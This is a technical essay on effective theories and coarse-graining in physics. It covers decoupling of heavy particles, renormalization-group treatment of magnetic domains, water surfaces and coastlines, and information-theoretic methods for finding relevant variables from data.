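1. A uniform gravitational field accelerates every part of a body equally and does not deform it. Only the variation of the field across the body does, and this has a strength of about Gm/r³.
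2. The coefficient that measures the deformation is about r_s⁵/G, as *Half-solution to the two-body problem in General Relativity* (2020) explains.
3. The tidal energy is the coefficient times the square of the field variation, or Gm²r_s⁵/r⁶. Divided by the ordinary gravitational energy Gm²/r, this is (r_s/r)⁵.
4. For a black hole, r_s is about Gm in units where the speed of light is 1. For any orbit, v² is about Gm/r, so r_s/r is about v².

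The tidal effect is therefore of order v¹⁰, the fifth post-Newtonian order. It ranges from about 10⁻¹⁰ of the leading term at v = 0.1 to 10⁻⁴ at v = 0.4. The effect is several thousand times larger than this estimate for a neutron star, which is less compact than a black hole. A neutron star's radius is about 12 km, roughly six times Gm, and the effect scales as the fifth power of that ratio.

Goldberger and Rothstein leave out absorption, which can matter at a lower order in v. When a light body orbits a much heavier black hole, the energy the hole absorbs first affects the motion at order v⁸.

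The order at which a body's size matters also depends on the theory of gravity. *Motion in alternative theories of gravity* (2009) considers theories with an additional field that can act on a body through the field's first derivative instead of its second. The effect of size is then of order (r_s/r)³, so it already appears at the third post-Newtonian order. A learner that assumed the wrong symmetries or fields would therefore misjudge the error from ignoring a distant body's size.

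### The object remains and its surface disappears

In both examples the object keeps a position and coefficients, but no variable specifies where its surface is. This is the case in which a boundary is reduced to a few numbers about the whole object. Those numbers depend on the object's size only in combination with its other properties. Goldberger and Rothstein illustrate matching with a metal sphere, whose electric and magnetic coefficients are fixed multiples of its radius cubed. A ball of paraffin wax about one and a half times as wide responds the same way to a uniform electric field, because wax responds more weakly for its volume. You therefore can't distinguish the two balls by measuring the electric field outside them.

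An uneven field can distinguish the two balls, because the wax ball responds to the unevenness about 2.6 times as strongly. But if the field comes from a charge a hundred metal-ball radii away, the metal ball's response to the unevenness contributes only a ten-thousandth as much energy as its response to the average field. An observer needs at least that precision to begin to separate size from material.

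A distant observer can learn even less about a spherical body left alone. The electric field outside it depends only on its charge, and the gravitational field only on its mass, whatever its radius. To measure the radius, the observer has to wait for a wave or another body to disturb it.

The proton's surface matters to the hydrogen atom's energy levels only when physicists calculate them to high accuracy. Manohar lists the properties of the proton that they need as the accuracy increases. The table gives the approximate size of each effect compared with the electron's binding energy.

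| Property of the proton | Size of its effect |
|---|---|
| Charge | 1 |
| Mass | 1/1,800 |
| Magnetic moment | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Radius of its charge | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

For most purposes the proton can be treated as a point charge with a mass, and its size matters only in the tenth decimal place. But which effects matter most depends on the question. The weak nuclear force shifts an atom's energy levels by even less than the proton's radius does, yet it is the main cause of the small differences between an atom's behaviour and that of its mirror image.

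The number of objects can also change. The waves from an inspiralling pair are longer than the distance between the two bodies by a factor of about 1/v. To describe these waves, Goldberger and Rothstein treat the pair as a single point with an energy, an angular momentum and a changing quadrupole, which describes how the pair's mass is spread out in different directions. The waves still carry information about the two bodies. At leading order, the wave frequency rises at a rate that depends on one combination of the two masses, and the corrections in v make it possible to work out each mass.

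Manohar's example of two clumps of charge has no such motion. Very accurate measurements from far away could still reveal the size of each clump, but only through patterns in many multipole coefficients. He adds that this is much easier for someone who already knows there is a smaller scale. A learner who has never come across the clumps might have all the information needed to distinguish them and still model them as one object.

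### When heavy particles drop out

For particles, physicists have a theorem about when the details drop out. In quantum theory, a particle too heavy to appear in an experiment can still affect it, because the calculation includes processes in which the particle exists briefly. In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved that, under certain conditions, these effects do not prevent a theory of the light particles alone from working. *Quantum Corrections in the Resonance Chiral Theory* states the decoupling theorem as

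Γₙ(g, m, M) = Z^(n/2) × Γ̃ₙ(g̃, m̃) + terms of order 1/M.

The left side is a quantity from the full theory that describes an interaction among n light particles. It depends on a coupling g, the light mass m and the heavy mass M. The right side is the same quantity in a theory without the heavy particle, with an adjusted coupling g̃ and mass m̃. Z is an overall factor that rescales the light field. In low-energy experiments, the heavy particle therefore only changes the values of parameters that physicists have to measure anyway and adds corrections that shrink as M grows.

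These changes in value can be large. Manohar shows that if the strength of the strong nuclear force is fixed at high energy, the proton's mass is proportional to the top quark's mass to the power 2/27. Doubling the top quark's mass would then make the proton about 5% heavier. An engineer can ignore this because the measured density of steel already includes the effect. For the same reason, a learner with coarse resolution can ignore finer physics if it measures its parameters at its own scale.

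The theorem has several conditions:

- The experiment's energy must be far below M.
- The full theory must be renormalizable, meaning that a finite number of measured parameters is enough to make its predictions finite at any accuracy. According to *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms*, the theory must also remain renormalizable after the heavy particle is removed.
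- The theory must have no spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the lowest-energy state lacks a symmetry of the equations. It must also have no chiral fermions, which are matter particles whose left- and right-handed forms interact differently.
- *Lattice determinations of the strong coupling* (2021) notes that the suppression of each process involving a heavy particle holds for the particular definition of the couplings that Appelquist and Carazzone used.

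The weak nuclear force does not meet these conditions. *Indirect CP-Violation* calls it a prominent example of non-decoupling, since the theory needs the heavy top quark as a partner for the lighter bottom quark. *Grand Unified Theories and Lepton-Flavour Violation* explains that decoupling depends on the source of the large mass. If the mass comes from a coupling, as the top quark's does, a heavier particle also interacts more strongly, so its effects need not shrink as its mass grows.

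Even so, an effective theory of the weak force works very well at low energies. Enrico Fermi wrote it in 1933, half a century before experimenters found the W particle that carries the force. Physicists can fix its main coefficient from the average lifetime of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and then predict the energies of the electrons that decaying muons emit. An effective theory can therefore exist even where the decoupling theorem fails, although the light particles alone may not form a renormalizable theory and some effects of the heavy particles may not fade. The theorem applies only to particles in quantum field theory, so for cells and firms someone has to show by measurement that the gap in scale exists.

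### Near the cutoff

The cutoff is the distance below which an effective theory does not apply. In particle physics, short distances correspond to high energies, so the cutoff is also an upper limit on energy. For Fermi's theory, the mass M of the W particle, about 80 GeV, sets this limit. The full theory contains the factor 1/(1 − x), where x is the square of the ratio of the energy transferred to M. Fermi's theory keeps only the first term of the series for this factor, 1 + x + x² + ….

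| Energy transferred, as a fraction of M | One term | Two terms | Ten terms | Full factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.0101 | 1.0101 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.81 | 4.62 | 5.26 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.21 | 27.3 | −4.76 |

At a tenth of the cutoff, the first dropped term is 0.01 and the actual error is 0.0101, so that term is an excellent estimate of the error. At nine tenths, the first dropped term is 0.81 but the actual error is 4.26. The estimate fails where the theory does, though a learner that adds terms one at a time gets some warning because the terms no longer shrink quickly. Above the cutoff, adding terms makes the answer worse, and fixing this requires including the W particle as a new variable.

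This simple factor has an exact formula, but interactions near a cutoff are usually harder to calculate. In *Renormalization Group Analysis of the Heavy Field Decoupling in a Scalar Theory*, Bonanno and Polonyi note that the decoupling theorem gives no clear prediction when the energy is close to the heavy mass. They expect effects there that no series in a small coupling would capture.

As the wavelength shortens, the learner may need a variable for an object's internal state long before it needs one for the object's surface. Light near hydrogen's excitation energy has a wavelength of about 122 nm, which is still more than a thousand times the atom's width. At this wavelength, the learner needs a variable for the state of the atom's electron, but it can still treat the atom as a point.

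### Turbulence has no gap

Stirred air contains eddies of every size from the scale of the stirring down to the Kolmogorov scale, where viscosity turns their motion into heat. The smallest eddies in the atmosphere are about a millimetre across, far larger than the roughly 70 nm that air molecules travel between collisions. *Functional renormalisation group for turbulence* (2022) puts the lower limit of the fluid equations at about the distance between collisions. Those equations are therefore a good effective theory of the molecules, with viscosity as one of the measured coefficients.

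The smaller eddies are hard to leave out. In Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size, so an eddy half as wide as another moves 79% as fast and lasts 63% as long. If a weather model leaves out everything smaller than a kilometre, the largest eddies it drops are nearly as wide, fast and long-lived as the smallest it keeps. The ratio δ is therefore close to 1, and the first term dropped is nearly as important as the last one kept.

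A magnet at its critical point has no gap in scale either, yet the renormalization group handles it well because few of its parameters are relevant. Turbulence has been harder to treat. *Renormalization Group Analysis of Turbulent Hydrodynamics* (2010) explains that the usual field-theory version of the method in effect expands around smooth flow, which is a poor starting point. Another difficulty is intermittency, the tendency of violent motion to come in bursts, which makes measurements depart from Kolmogorov's predictions. *Nonperturbative renormalization group approach to turbulence* describes an approach that relates these departures to the largest scale of the flow, so the calculation would have to eliminate large eddies instead of small ones.

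Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. *Exact renormalization group analysis of turbulent transport by the shear flow* (2013) acknowledges the method's limited past success with equations of this kind but attributes it to an approximate scheme. Its exact version recovers the known rigorous results for a simplified model in which a given flow carries a substance along. *Functional Renormalization for Elastic Burgulence* (2026) describes a version that follows the whole model from scale to scale as very successful for turbulence in two and three dimensions.

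These methods describe averages over the flow, such as how the velocities at two points are related, and can succeed without giving each eddy a short list of coefficients. An eddy contains smaller eddies that move almost as fast as it does, so it doesn't reduce to a point as an atom does. Its edge also depends on how much of the smaller motion the observer smooths away.

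## Locating a surface at different resolutions

Magnetic domains, the surface of water and coastlines are better than eddies for testing whether boundaries survive a change of resolution, because people mostly agree about what lies on each side of each boundary.

### Islands in a magnet

A domain is a connected patch of spins that point the same way, and a wall separates it from its neighbours. In *Problems in Physics with Many Scales of Length*, Wilson simulated a square grid of about 236,000 spins at three temperatures: 22% above the transition temperature Tc, exactly at Tc, and 1% below it. He replaced each block of three by three spins with one block spin pointing the same way as the majority, and did this four times. The last lattice had 36 block spins, each representing 6,561 original spins.

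A single island of downward spins in an upward lattice shows how long a small domain lasts.

1. Let R be the island's radius, a the original spacing and b the width of a block in spins.
2. Each step divides the radius by b, measured in current spacings. After n steps it is (R/a)/bⁿ.
3. The island disappears when it no longer makes up most of any block, which happens once its radius is about one current spacing.
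4. Setting (R/a)/bⁿ equal to 1 gives n = log_b(R/a).

With b = 3, an island with a starting radius of 100 spacings has a radius of 33, 11, 3.7 and then 1.2 spacings after successive steps. It lasts four steps, or five if it sits in the middle of a block. An island with three times the radius lasts only one step longer. How long a long, thin island lasts depends on its width, so a strip four spins wide is gone after two or three steps, whatever its length. An effective theory can keep a small object as a point with a few coefficients, but a block spin has no coefficient to record a lost island.

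The island's wall stays close to its original position until the island vanishes. Each majority step moves a straight wall to the nearest block edge, which is at most one old spacing away. Over four steps, the shifts total at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 original spacings, just under half the width of the final blocks.

Taking the majority also removes stray spins from large domains. Suppose each spin in an upward domain has a 10% chance of pointing down, independently of the others. A block of nine then has a downward majority only about once in 1,100 blocks, and after a second step errors are too rare to matter. Keeping the middle spin of each block instead removes small islands at about the same rate, but a tenth of the spins in the upward domain still point down after every step.

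In a real magnet the errors are correlated, so the majority rule removes them more slowly. At 1% below Tc, the exact solution of the square lattice gives a correlation length of about 28 spacings, with 84% of the spins pointing the same way. Wilson's blocks were 27 spacings wide after three steps and 81 after four, when his lattice was nearly uniform. Closer to Tc the majority is smaller, and Wilson points out that the eye can seldom detect it in the original lattice, though it becomes obvious after several steps. A learner with coarse resolution would find the majority more easily than one that sees every spin.

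At a temperature 22% above Tc, the correlation length is only about three lattice spacings. Wilson's lattice looked more random after each step, and its large-scale structure disappeared. The final lattice still had patches, as a grid of fair coin tosses does, but each block spin gave almost no information about its neighbor, so drawing a boundary around a patch doesn't help with prediction.

Exactly at Tc, large patches remained at every stage. In *Exact results for the universal area distribution of clusters*, Cardy and Ziff calculated that in a two-dimensional Ising magnet at Tc, the number of domains per unit area that enclose an area greater than A is C/A, with C about 0.0115. In a lattice of a million spins, about 115 domains enclose more than 100 spins. After one majority step the lattice has 111,000 block spins, and the formula gives about 13 domains of more than 100 blocks. It gives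 the same number for domains of more than 900 spins in the original lattice, because 100 blocks cover 900 spins. Each domain still vanishes when the blocks reach its size, but larger domains have shrunk in block units to replace it, so the lattice looks statistically the same.

The visible patches are a better guide in two dimensions than in three. Janke and Schakel note in *Fractal Structure of Spin Clusters and Domain Walls in two-dimensional Ising Model* that the patches start to join up across the lattice exactly at Tc.

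### Ripples on still water

Moving molecules constantly raise ripples on still water, and surface tension pulls them flat. Physicists call these ripples capillary waves and calculate their average height from the energy needed to form each one.

1. A ripple increases the area of the surface, which costs an energy γ per unit of area, where γ is the surface tension. For a gentle ripple, the cost per unit of flat area is γq²/2 times its mean squared height, where q is 2π divided by the wavelength.
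2. At temperature T, each independent ripple has an average energy of kT/2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. On a patch of area S, its mean squared height is therefore kT/(γq²S).
3. A patch L wide has room for wavelengths from L down to a shortest length l, about the size of a molecule. Short wavelengths are more numerous: between q and q + dq there are Sq dq/2π ripples.
4. Multiplying the last two results and adding up over all wavelengths gives

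w² = (kT/2πγ) ln(L/l).

Here w is the width of the surface, meaning the typical distance by which it departs from its average height. IAPWS's *Revised Release on Surface Tension of Ordinary Water Substance* (2014), the reference table of an international association for the properties of water and steam, puts γ at 71.98 millinewtons per metre at 25 °C. With l = 0.3 nm, the formula gives these widths:

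| Width of the patch | Width of the surface | Surface width as a fraction of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 0.18 nm | 1/56 |
| 1 µm | 0.27 nm | 1/3,700 |
| 3 mm | 0.38 nm | 1/8,000,000 |

Making a patch of water 300,000 times wider only about doubles the thickness of its surface. Once the patch is more than a few millimetres wide, gravity flattens the ripples, so the surface stops getting thicker. The surface of water is therefore a sharp boundary to a learner whose smallest unit is a millimetre.

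A learner's resolution also divides the ripples into shape and blur. Suppose a learner can distinguish points 10 nm apart along the 3 mm patch and can measure height much more finely. It can follow the ripples longer than 10 nm, which move the surface up and down by about 0.34 nm. It sees the shorter ripples only as a blur of 0.18 nm. The squares of these two numbers add up to the square of 0.38, so making the resolution coarser turns shape into blur without changing that sum.

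### Where the surface is at one moment

The formula takes for granted that the water has a surface with a height at each point. Close up there are only molecules, which keep changing places. Willard and Chandler (2009), in *Instantaneous Liquid Interfaces*, give a procedure for finding the surface from their positions:

1. Replace the oxygen atom of each molecule with a smooth cloud, a Gaussian of width s.
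2. Add the clouds to get a density at every point.
3. Draw the surface where this density is about half that of the liquid.

The width s is a smoothing length that someone must choose before the procedure can give a surface. Willard and Chandler used 0.24 nm because molecules in liquid water are correlated over a distance of about one molecular diameter. They checked this choice by measuring the total surface area the procedure found in a simulation of 1,387 molecules. With a smaller s, the total was larger than the area of a flat sheet, because gaps between molecules counted as bubbles and the surface folded over itself. At 0.24 nm, the bubbles and folds almost disappeared.

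The result is a wavy sheet whose ripples change within tens of picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Density falls smoothly from liquid to vapour when it is measured from the average height of the water, but when it is measured from the wavy sheet, it rises and falls in layers, and the change from liquid to vapour takes about one molecular diameter. The capillary formula suggests why averaging hides the layers. For the 3.6 nm wide patch that was simulated, it gives a width of 0.15 nm for the blurring caused by ripples, nearly as large as the 0.17 nm between the sheet and the first layer of molecules. The boundary therefore appears smooth to an observer that averages over time, but sharp and moving to one with finer time resolution.

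The moving surface also helps with prediction. Willard and Chandler followed two pairs of melittin, a small protein, as they came together in water. The pairs touched at one end and then closed like a zipper, while tunnels of vapour opened between the parts that were still apart. Willard and Chandler argue that the joint motion of the water molecules would be hard to detect without drawing the surface.

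The effect of s is easiest to calculate for an ideal drop of radius R with a sharp edge. Smoothing moves the half-density surface inwards by about s²/R, which is 0.01 nm for a drop of radius 5 nm and s = 0.24 nm. If s is more than about 0.65R, the density is below half even at the centre, and the procedure finds no drop. An island in a magnet disappears at the same limit. Drawing the surface at a quarter of the liquid's density instead of half also moves it, outwards by 0.67s, or 0.16 nm, for a flat, sharp-edged liquid.

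The same choice arises in other simulations. *Spontaneous Recovery of Superhydrophobicity on Nanotextured Surfaces* (2015), which uses the method to find dry regions on a rough surface under water, notes that the exact location and shape of the boundary depend on the parameters but that its qualitative findings should still hold. *A Stochastic Phase-Field Model Computed From Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics* (2009) found that the width of the boundary between a crystal and its liquid varied with the smoothing length. But the change from solid to liquid spanned at least several layers of atoms, which was several times the smoothing length, so smoothing alone could not have produced it. *Reproducible capillary fluctuation analysis of solid-liquid interfaces for stiffness and anisotropy calculations* (2026) reports that averaging over large bins suppresses real short ripples, while bins that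 are too small contain too few atoms for a steady average.

### When water loses its surface

The surface tension between liquid water and its vapour falls as water approaches its critical point, 374 °C, where it reaches zero. At 370 °C, IAPWS gives a surface tension of 0.45 millinewtons per metre, less than a hundredth of the value at room temperature. The correlation length at 370 °C is about 2 nm, and ripples shorter than this are not meaningful. With l = 2 nm, the surface of a patch 1 µm wide is about 4.4 nm thick, 16 times as thick as at room temperature.

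According to the IAPWS formula, surface tension vanishes roughly as the distance from the critical temperature raised to the power 1.26. The correlation length grows as that distance to the power −0.63, so surface tension times the correlation length squared stays nearly constant. Apart from the slowly varying logarithm, w is therefore a nearly fixed multiple of the correlation length. A learner whose resolution is much coarser than the correlation length still finds a sharp surface. But the correlation length grows without limit near the critical point, so it eventually exceeds any given resolution.

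Wilson describes a fluid at its critical point as drops of liquid mixed with bubbles of gas, in all sizes from single molecules up to the whole vessel. The fluid turns milky when the largest drops and bubbles reach a few hundred nanometres, about the wavelength of light. It stays milky as they grow to millimetres or centimetres, because the small ones remain. Above the critical temperature there is only one phase, so there is no surface between liquid and vapour to find at any resolution.

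### The length of a coast

To measure a coast, a geographer can walk a pair of dividers along a map, with the points a fixed distance G apart, and count the steps. Lewis Fry Richardson collected such measurements and found that the total length follows

L(G) = F × G^(1−D),

where F and D are constants for each coast or border. Mandelbrot (1967), in *How long is the coast of Britain*, interpreted D as a dimension. It is 1 for a smooth curve, whose measured length settles down as the steps get shorter, and larger for a coast whose bays contain smaller bays. For the west coast of Britain D is 1.25, so going from a 100 km ruler to a 1 km ruler multiplies the length by 100^0.25, or 3.2.

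The walls between domains in a magnet at its critical temperature, Tc, follow the same kind of law. *Stochastic Loewner Evolution* (2007) explains that a wall is nearly straight at low temperature but has kinks at every scale above the lattice spacing at Tc. In two dimensions, the walls between visible domains have D = 11/8. The last row of the table is for the Fortuin–Kasteleyn clusters, which lie inside those domains.

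| Boundary | D | Increase in length when the ruler is 100 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Coast of South Africa | 1.02 | 1.1 times |
| Coast of Australia | 1.13 | 1.8 times |
| Land border of Spain and Portugal | 1.14 | 1.9 times |
| West coast of Britain | 1.25 | 3.2 times |
| Visible domains at Tc | 1.375 | 5.6 times |
| Fortuin–Kasteleyn clusters at Tc | 1.667 | 22 times |

The last two values of D come from theory. Janke and Schakel tested them in simulations and found good agreement overall, but the value for the Fortuin–Kasteleyn boundaries was slightly too low on their larger lattices, and they could not determine why.

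As the ruler gets shorter, the measured length of a coast grows, but the line between land and sea hardly moves. Both ends of each ruler lie on the coast, so the coast between them can't be far from the ruler. The Koch snowflake is a mathematical curve with D = 1.26, close to the value for Britain's west coast. When the ruler length G matches one of the segment lengths used to build the curve, no part of the curve is more than 0.29G from the ruler. On a coast of similar shape, a 100 km ruler could miss the true line by about 29 km and a 1 km ruler by about 300 m. The area that a ruler puts on the wrong side of the line is proportional to the number of steps times G², and so to G^(2−D). For Britain's west coast, changing from the 100 km ruler to the 1 km ruler reduces this area about 32-fold and more than triples the measured length.

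Two lines can run very close together and still differ in length. A staircase between opposite corners of a square one metre wide is two metres long, however small its steps, but the diagonal it follows is 1.41 metres long. A learner that has located a boundary accurately may therefore be badly wrong about its length.

According to a review in MacTutor's collection *Benoit Mandelbrot Books*, the law holds only from hundreds of kilometres down to perhaps metres, where "geography stops and pebbles begin". Tides can make the coast's position ambiguous at much coarser scales. On a beach that rises one metre in fifty, a four-metre tide moves the waterline 200 metres, so a map finer than that needs a time of day or a rule for averaging.

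Ordinary water differs from a coast because almost all its extra area comes from the shortest ripples. The capillary calculation gives about 9% more area than a flat sheet for a learner that resolves ripples down to 1 nm, and 0.09% more for one that resolves them only down to 10 nm. Learners with resolution coarser than 10 nm would agree almost exactly on the area.

### What learners at different resolutions would agree on

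| Property of a boundary | Effect of a coarser resolution |
|---|---|
| Existence | None until the resolution is about the size of the object, if the system is in a phase that has such objects |
| Position | Changes by no more than about the new resolution |
| Width | More ripples count as blur, but the width grows very slowly except near a critical point |
| Length or area | Settles to a fixed value for a smooth boundary, but keeps falling as a power of the resolution for a rough one |

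Position is thus the best property for checking whether two learners have found the same boundary, provided that both can resolve the object and average over similar times. The learners can still reconcile their length measurements if they know how measured length changes with ruler size. A learner that has used rulers of 100 km and 50 km can estimate D and F, and use them to predict the length another learner will measure with a 1 km ruler.

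## Finding the relevant variables from data alone

The calculations so far began with a known model and a rule for grouping its variables. A learner usually has only data, such as thousands of snapshots of a magnet's spins, and has to work out from them which combinations of variables to keep. There are several methods for this, and each starts with a choice of what those combinations should predict.

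### Keeping what a block tells about distant surroundings

A variable that matters at large scales should carry information about distant parts of the system. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Divide each snapshot into a small block V, a buffer zone around it about as wide as the block, and the surroundings E beyond the buffer.
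2. Choose a rule that gives each arrangement of the block a summary H with only a few possible values.
3. Use the snapshots to estimate the mutual information between the summary and the surroundings, I(H;E) = Σ P(h,e) log₂ [P(h,e) / (P(h)P(e))], where the sum runs over all values h of the summary and e of the surroundings.
4. Adjust the rule until this number stops rising.
5. Apply the rule to every block and repeat the procedure on the coarser snapshots.

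The buffer keeps out short-range correlations. Suppose the record contains pairs of neighbouring spins that always match but have no connection with anything else. Without a buffer, if one of these pairs straddles the edge of the block, a summary can gain a full bit by copying the inner spin, even though that bit provides no information about anything further away.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel used a small neural network as the rule and tested it on the square Ising lattice. They gave it 5,000 snapshots at each temperature but no formula for the energy. For blocks of two by two spins, it learned to weight all four spins equally, which is the majority rule. Repeating the step made snapshots from below the transition temperature look colder and those from above it look hotter, which located the transition to within 1%. The two researchers also estimated the correlation-length exponent ν, which is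 1/y for temperature, at 1.0 ± 0.15. The exact value is 1, and their range corresponds to y between 0.87 and 1.18. This is no more precise than the crude triangular scheme, which gave y = 0.88, but that scheme needed the model and a rule chosen in advance.

For blocks of six by six spins, the weights concentrated along the edge of the block. Only neighbouring spins interact in this model, so the edge spins carry all the information that the block has about the outside, and they form a Markov blanket for the interior. But the researchers chose the square shape of the block, and the edge of any other shape would also form a Markov blanket for its interior.

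The dimer model is a harder test because its large-scale variables look nothing like its small-scale ones. Each dimer covers two neighbouring sites of a square lattice, and every site belongs to exactly one dimer. To find the large-scale variables, physicists colour the sites like a chessboard and draw an arrow along each dimer from its black site to its white one. They then subtract a quarter of an arrow from each of the four links at every site. The flow into each site now equals the flow out, as in an electric field without charges. The arrows line up where dimers form a brick pattern, which makes the average field strong, but they alternate and cancel where dimers form columns.

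The trained summaries responded to this field, although the network had only the positions of the dimers. Koch-Janusz and Ringel had also added pairs of strongly coupled spins, with each pair independent of the dimers and of the other pairs. The network gave these pairs no weight, despite their regular pattern. A similar network trained in the usual way, to reproduce whole snapshots, learned patterns that had no overlap with the field.

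Relabelling the contents of the block or its surroundings leaves the mutual information between them unchanged, so in principle the best summary doesn't depend on how the learner encodes its record. This holds only if the relabelling keeps the two regions separate, because "distant" has no meaning in a code that mixes near and far spins.

### How the size of the summary affects the answer

If a summary keeps everything that a block knows about its surroundings, the next, coarser model stays simple. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, proved this for interactions of limited range. For a chain, the main steps are short:

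1. Make each block long enough that it interacts only with the blocks next to it. Given the full contents of one block, everything to its left is then independent of everything to its right.
2. If the summary keeps all the information about the surroundings, the full contents add nothing once the summary is known.
3. So the left and right surroundings are also independent given the summary alone.
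4. The coarse model therefore needs no direct coupling across the block, and its interactions reach no further than before.

(Independence given a summary is also half the definition of a natural latent, which concerns variables that two learners share.)

Most summaries can't meet the condition in step 2. In the chain of spins, a block's two end spins together contain all its information about the surroundings, and a single up-or-down summary can't store both, so the learner has to choose which information to lose. The table shows how much of the information a block of two spins keeps for K = 0.1 and a one-spin buffer on each side.

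| Summary of a two-spin block | Share of the block's information about its surroundings |
|---|---|
| The sum of the spins (−2, 0 or 2) | 55% |
| One of the two spins | 50% |
| Majority, with a coin toss to settle ties | 30% |

The sum is a better variable than either spin, but it has three values, and reducing it to two makes it worse than a single spin. The difference depends on the strength of the coupling. With K = 1 it is small, because the two spins nearly always agree: one spin keeps 76% and the majority 74%.

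Lenggenhager and colleagues found that rules that keep more of this information also produce simpler models of the chain, with weaker long-range and many-spin couplings. For two-by-two blocks on a square lattice, a different rule, the majority rule, does better, so no single coarse-graining rule is best for every system. Two learners with the same record and the same target may also keep different variables because one has room for a third value.

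### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, a method for compressing data of any kind, lets the learner choose how much to keep. It selects the summary that minimises

I(H;V) − β I(H;E).

The first term penalizes each bit the summary keeps about the block, and the second rewards each bit it provides about the surroundings by β. The summary must keep at least one bit about the block for each bit it provides about the surroundings, so when β is below 1 the best summary keeps nothing. As β increases past a threshold, the best summary starts to keep one feature, and it adds more at higher thresholds. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method is the limit of very large β with a fixed number of summary values.

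In a system at its critical point, Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, showed that the first feature is the most relevant variable in the renormalization group's sense. They considered a lattice wrapped into a cylinder of circumference L, with a buffer of length ℓ between the block and the surroundings. Each large-scale variable has a scaling dimension Δ, which equals the number of spatial dimensions minus its exponent y. The most relevant variable therefore has the smallest Δ. A variable's correlation across the buffer shrinks by the factor

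ε = e^(−2πΔℓ/L).

In the two-dimensional Ising model, y is 1.875 for the magnetic field and 1 for temperature. This gives Δ = 0.125 for the magnetization, which the field acts on, and Δ = 1 for the energy, which temperature acts on.

| Length of the buffer | ε for magnetization | ε for energy | β at the first threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/2 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 2.2 |
| L | 0.46 | 0.0019 | 4.8 |
| 2L | 0.21 | 0.0000035 | 23 |

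A long buffer lets almost nothing through except the magnetization. Gordon and colleagues proved that the best summary then depends on the block only through r, the value of the most relevant variable on the edge facing the surroundings:

P(h | block) ∝ P(h) exp(β ε² r ⟨r⟩ₕ),

where ⟨r⟩ₕ is the average of r when the summary is h. Below β = 1/ε², the only solution ignores the block. Just above this value, a two-valued summary begins to follow r, weakly at first.

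The result rests on several assumptions:

- The system is in equilibrium and has short-range interactions.
- One variable is more relevant than all the others.
- The buffer is much longer than the circumference.
- The explicit solution applies only just above the first threshold.
- The link to scaling dimensions requires a critical system on a wide cylinder.

To check the theory numerically, Gordon and colleagues solved the bottleneck equations for a critical Ising model on a cylinder three sites around. The threshold and the summary's probabilities agreed closely with the theory. This is a good test of the algebra, but a ring of three spins has only eight arrangements, so the result provides little evidence about how well the method works on large or messy data.

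A summary with too few values can also break the symmetries of the data. Gordon and colleagues show that near the first threshold a summary with enough values respects these symmetries, and they construct a case in which a two-valued summary breaks a fourfold symmetry. A learner could therefore find a variable that lacks the system's symmetry.

The buffer makes the theorem less surprising. If only one variable's influence crosses the buffer, any method that rewards information about the far side has to keep that variable. The result therefore depends mostly on the choice of a distant target.

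### Which parameters remain measurable

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) calculates which of a model's parameters an observer can still measure after the data are blurred. It uses Fisher information, which limits how precisely a parameter can be estimated. With N independent observations, the standard error is at least 1/√(N × Fisher information). For several parameters, Fisher information is a matrix whose eigenvectors are the parameter combinations that the data determine well or badly.

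The first example is diffusion. Particles hop along a line, and seven parameters set how often they stay put or move up to three sites either way. After one step, an observer who records where the particles land can measure all seven equally well. After many steps, only a few combinations of them are easy to measure, chiefly the drift, the rate of spreading and any change in the total number of particles.

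This is because a particle's position is a sum of t hops, which makes the Fisher information about the nth cumulant of a single hop approximately t^(2−n)/n!, with the typical hop length as the unit. The table uses this formula to estimate how many particles an observer has to track to measure each property to within 0.1.

| Property of one hop | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
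|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (drift) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance (spreading) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Third cumulant (lopsidedness) | 6,000 | 60,000 | 6 million |
| Fourth cumulant (heaviness of tails) | 240,000 | 24 million | 240 billion |

An observer who starts measuring late can therefore describe the particles with a drift and a diffusion constant, and would need a very large experiment to find anything else.

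The second example is the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point, with extra couplings between more distant spins. Each doubling of the spacing leaves a quarter as many spins and multiplies a small deviation in a parameter by 2^y. The information about the parameter depends on the square of that factor. For temperature, y = 1, so the two effects cancel and the information stays about the same. For an irrelevant parameter with y = −2, each doubling leaves 1/64 of the information, and after five doublings the parameter's error bar is about 33,000 times wider. In the calculations by Machta and colleagues, the combinations that correspond to temperature and magnetic field stayed measurable while the others became harder to measure.

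Quinn and colleagues' distinction between preserved and compressed differences, described earlier, describes the same effect. But a learner that has only recorded data can't use this method directly, because the method requires a model whose parameters the learner can vary. The method also only ranks those parameters and doesn't construct a summary variable from the data.

### Grouping neurons without a map

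In the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps animals keep track of where they are, neighbouring cells can behave very differently. *Coarse Graining, Fixed Points, and Scaling in a Large Population of Neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses correlation instead of distance. Its data are recordings of more than 1,000 cells from mice running along a virtual track.

1. Find the two cells whose activity is most strongly correlated.
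2. Replace them with the sum of their activities, rescaled to a standard size.
3. Do the same with the remaining cells until every cell has a partner.
4. Treat the pairs as new cells and repeat, which gives clusters of 4, 8, 16 and so on.

The variance of a cluster's total activity grew roughly as K^1.4, where K is the number of cells in the cluster. The exponent would be 1 if the cells were independent and 2 if they were identical. The probability that a whole cluster was silent fell as exp(−aK^0.88), while for independent cells the exponent of K would be 1. Larger clusters also fluctuated more slowly. The distribution of activity approached a fixed shape different from the bell curve produced by the independent random numbers in the first example. Meshulam and colleagues suggested that a nontrivial fixed point describes the network, meaning one where the parts still affect one another.

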